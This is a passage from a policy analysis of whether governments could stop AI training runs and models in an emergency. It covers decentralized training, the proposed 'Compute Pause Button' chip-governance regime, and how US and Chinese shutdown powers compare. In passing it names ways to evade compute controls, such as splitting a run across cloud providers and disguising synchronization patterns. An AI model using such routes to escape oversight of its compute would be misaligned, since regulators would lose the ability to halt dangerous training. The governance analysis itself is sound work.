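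The Covenant run also depended on central services. Participants uploaded their updates to storage run by Cloudflare, an American company, and a program called a validator chose which updates to use. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, a progress report from the network behind the run, explains that the leading validator also kept the checkpoints that new participants needed. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, the run would probably have stopped until the participants arranged other storage. An official who understood the system could have interrupted the run without finding all the chips.

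Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes the early stages of training a model with 100 billion parameters on single GPUs around the world, at about 65 percent of the speed of a comparable data center. Macrocosmos developed the technology, so the speed claim needs independent testing. The run divides the model into 16 stages, and losing every machine that handles one stage could stall training unless the network had a spare copy of that stage.

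The model in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* (2026) was trained through a competition, so there was no single continuous run to interrupt. Contestants separately trained models to beat the best one so far, which was replaced 203 times in 70 days. The final model had only 10 billion parameters, but anyone with the latest winner could have continued training it after the organizers stopped. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes going further by dividing training into tasks small enough for consumer computers.

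The computing used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because organizers would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have trained a model of roughly GPT-4's scale in 100 days at its peak, if its machines had been suitable.

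Spreading training across many sites also makes it less efficient. Epoch AI cites experiments in which using eight sites instead of one had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites might need six times as much computing power as a single data center to produce an equally good model. A developer in a hurry would still prefer a large data center, which is easier for a government to find.

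Officials can probably still stop the largest training runs, but they may lose the ability to stop runs the size of those from a few years ago. A model from a run that size could still be dangerous if someone trained it for a narrow purpose such as hacking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of controls built into chips and data centers, warns that even frontier runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

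### The Compute Pause Button

If a national order can't reach everything, governments could try to agree on an international one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. Regulators would track chips from the factory to the data center, restrict who could buy or rent them, and eventually use chips that enforce the limit themselves.

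| Part | How it would work | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Governments license sales of powerful chips | In use, but not under a global agreement |
| Customer checks | Cloud companies verify who is renting large amounts of computing | Common in banking; proposed for American clouds |
| Chip registry | Manufacturers report what they make and where it goes | Needs an international body |
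| Offline licensing | A chip stops after a set amount of work unless its owner gets a new license | Possible within a year through software updates, but easy to tamper with |
| Limits on linking chips | Hardware or cabling prevents large clusters | Possible within a year, but distributed training gets around it |
| Model locking | Chips encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved machines | One to five years away |
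| Tamper-proof computation limits | A sealed processor counts the calculations and stops the chip | Several years away |

Offline licensing comes closest to a way of shutting chips down remotely. A regulator could refuse to renew licenses during an emergency, and the chips would stop without anyone entering the building, but only when their existing licenses ran out. If each license lasted 30 days and the renewal dates were spread evenly, half the chips would still be running after 15 days. One-day licenses would be much faster, but a fault at the licensing office could shut down ordinary businesses within a day.

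The proposal is better at preventing a dangerous training run than at ending an emergency. A limit on training would not affect models that already existed, and model locking would not stop the original developer from misusing its own model. The limit could also miss decentralized runs. One limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention is 10²⁵ calculations, about 20 times what Covenant used. If decentralized runs kept growing 20-fold a year, they would reach that limit in about a year, but a regulator would still have to find them.

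A company could also divide a large training run among several cloud providers so that each part stayed below the limit. Kryś and colleagues think regulators might detect this from the data passing between the sites, but only if the providers shared information. The machines in one decentralized run synchronized every 38 minutes, but the organizers could have changed the timing to make the pattern harder to recognize.

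Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that political will might be lacking, but they don't set out what China and the United States would each have to accept. Their design implies that China would have to tell foreigners how many AI chips Huawei makes and let inspectors into data centers owned by its state telecom companies. It would also have to trust chips with built-in limits. In July 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that they existed, but the episode suggests that Beijing would object to an American chip that did have an off switch.

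The United States would have to let an international body, presumably with Chinese members, refuse permission for a training run at Google or OpenAI. American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so an equal limit on the size of a run would restrict them more. Trump has said he doesn't mind guardrails as long as the country keeps its lead, so he might not accept a limit that let China catch up.

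A limit on chip production would have the opposite effect, because it could leave China permanently behind. Al Ramiah and colleagues name the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of who might set production quotas. China could hardly accept quotas from a group that excluded it, and a system without China would not cover the chips Huawei makes.

They point to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as evidence that countries can accept inspections and limits on a dangerous technology. The treaty has 191 members, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and built nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors look for particular materials, whereas AI inspectors would have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same chips.

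A joint stop lasting a few days would not require new chips or a licensing body, because each government could order its own companies to halt named training runs. But each would want proof that the other had stopped, and the available checks are weak against a government that wants to cheat.

### What each government can stop

These ratings assume that domestic operators obey and that officials know what they are looking for.

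| Target | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model from a domestic developer | Almost fully | Almost fully |
| A large training run by a domestic company | Almost fully at home, mostly abroad | Almost fully at home, partly abroad |
| A published model | Large domestic services, but few private copies | Large domestic services, but few private copies |
| Worldwide AI computing | Partly | Hardly at all |

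A closed model is the easiest to shut down because its developer controls the weights and knows which companies run it. The rating would fall to "partly" if someone had stolen a copy. Neither government can do much about the other country's closed models except block its own residents' access, as China already does with ChatGPT and Claude.

A large training run still needs so many chips that hiding it would be difficult. Either government could stop one at home, or abroad if one of its companies still controlled the work. The United States has an advantage abroad because its companies own many of the foreign data centers they use, while Chinese companies more often rent. The developer could resume from a checkpoint after the order ended, or sooner if officials had missed a copy.

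Published models pose almost the same problem for both governments. China has more influence over the developers of the leading ones, but that influence no longer helps once the weights are public. Either government could make such a model harder to use on a large scale but could not get rid of it.

The United States and China differ most in how much of the world's AI computing power they could try to shut down. Seven American companies own about 78 percent of it, so the US government could try to stop most of it through firms under its jurisdiction, although host governments and courts might resist. Chinese companies own about 5 percent. Even if the Chinese government stopped all of that and everything Chinese companies rented abroad, most of the world's AI computing would continue.
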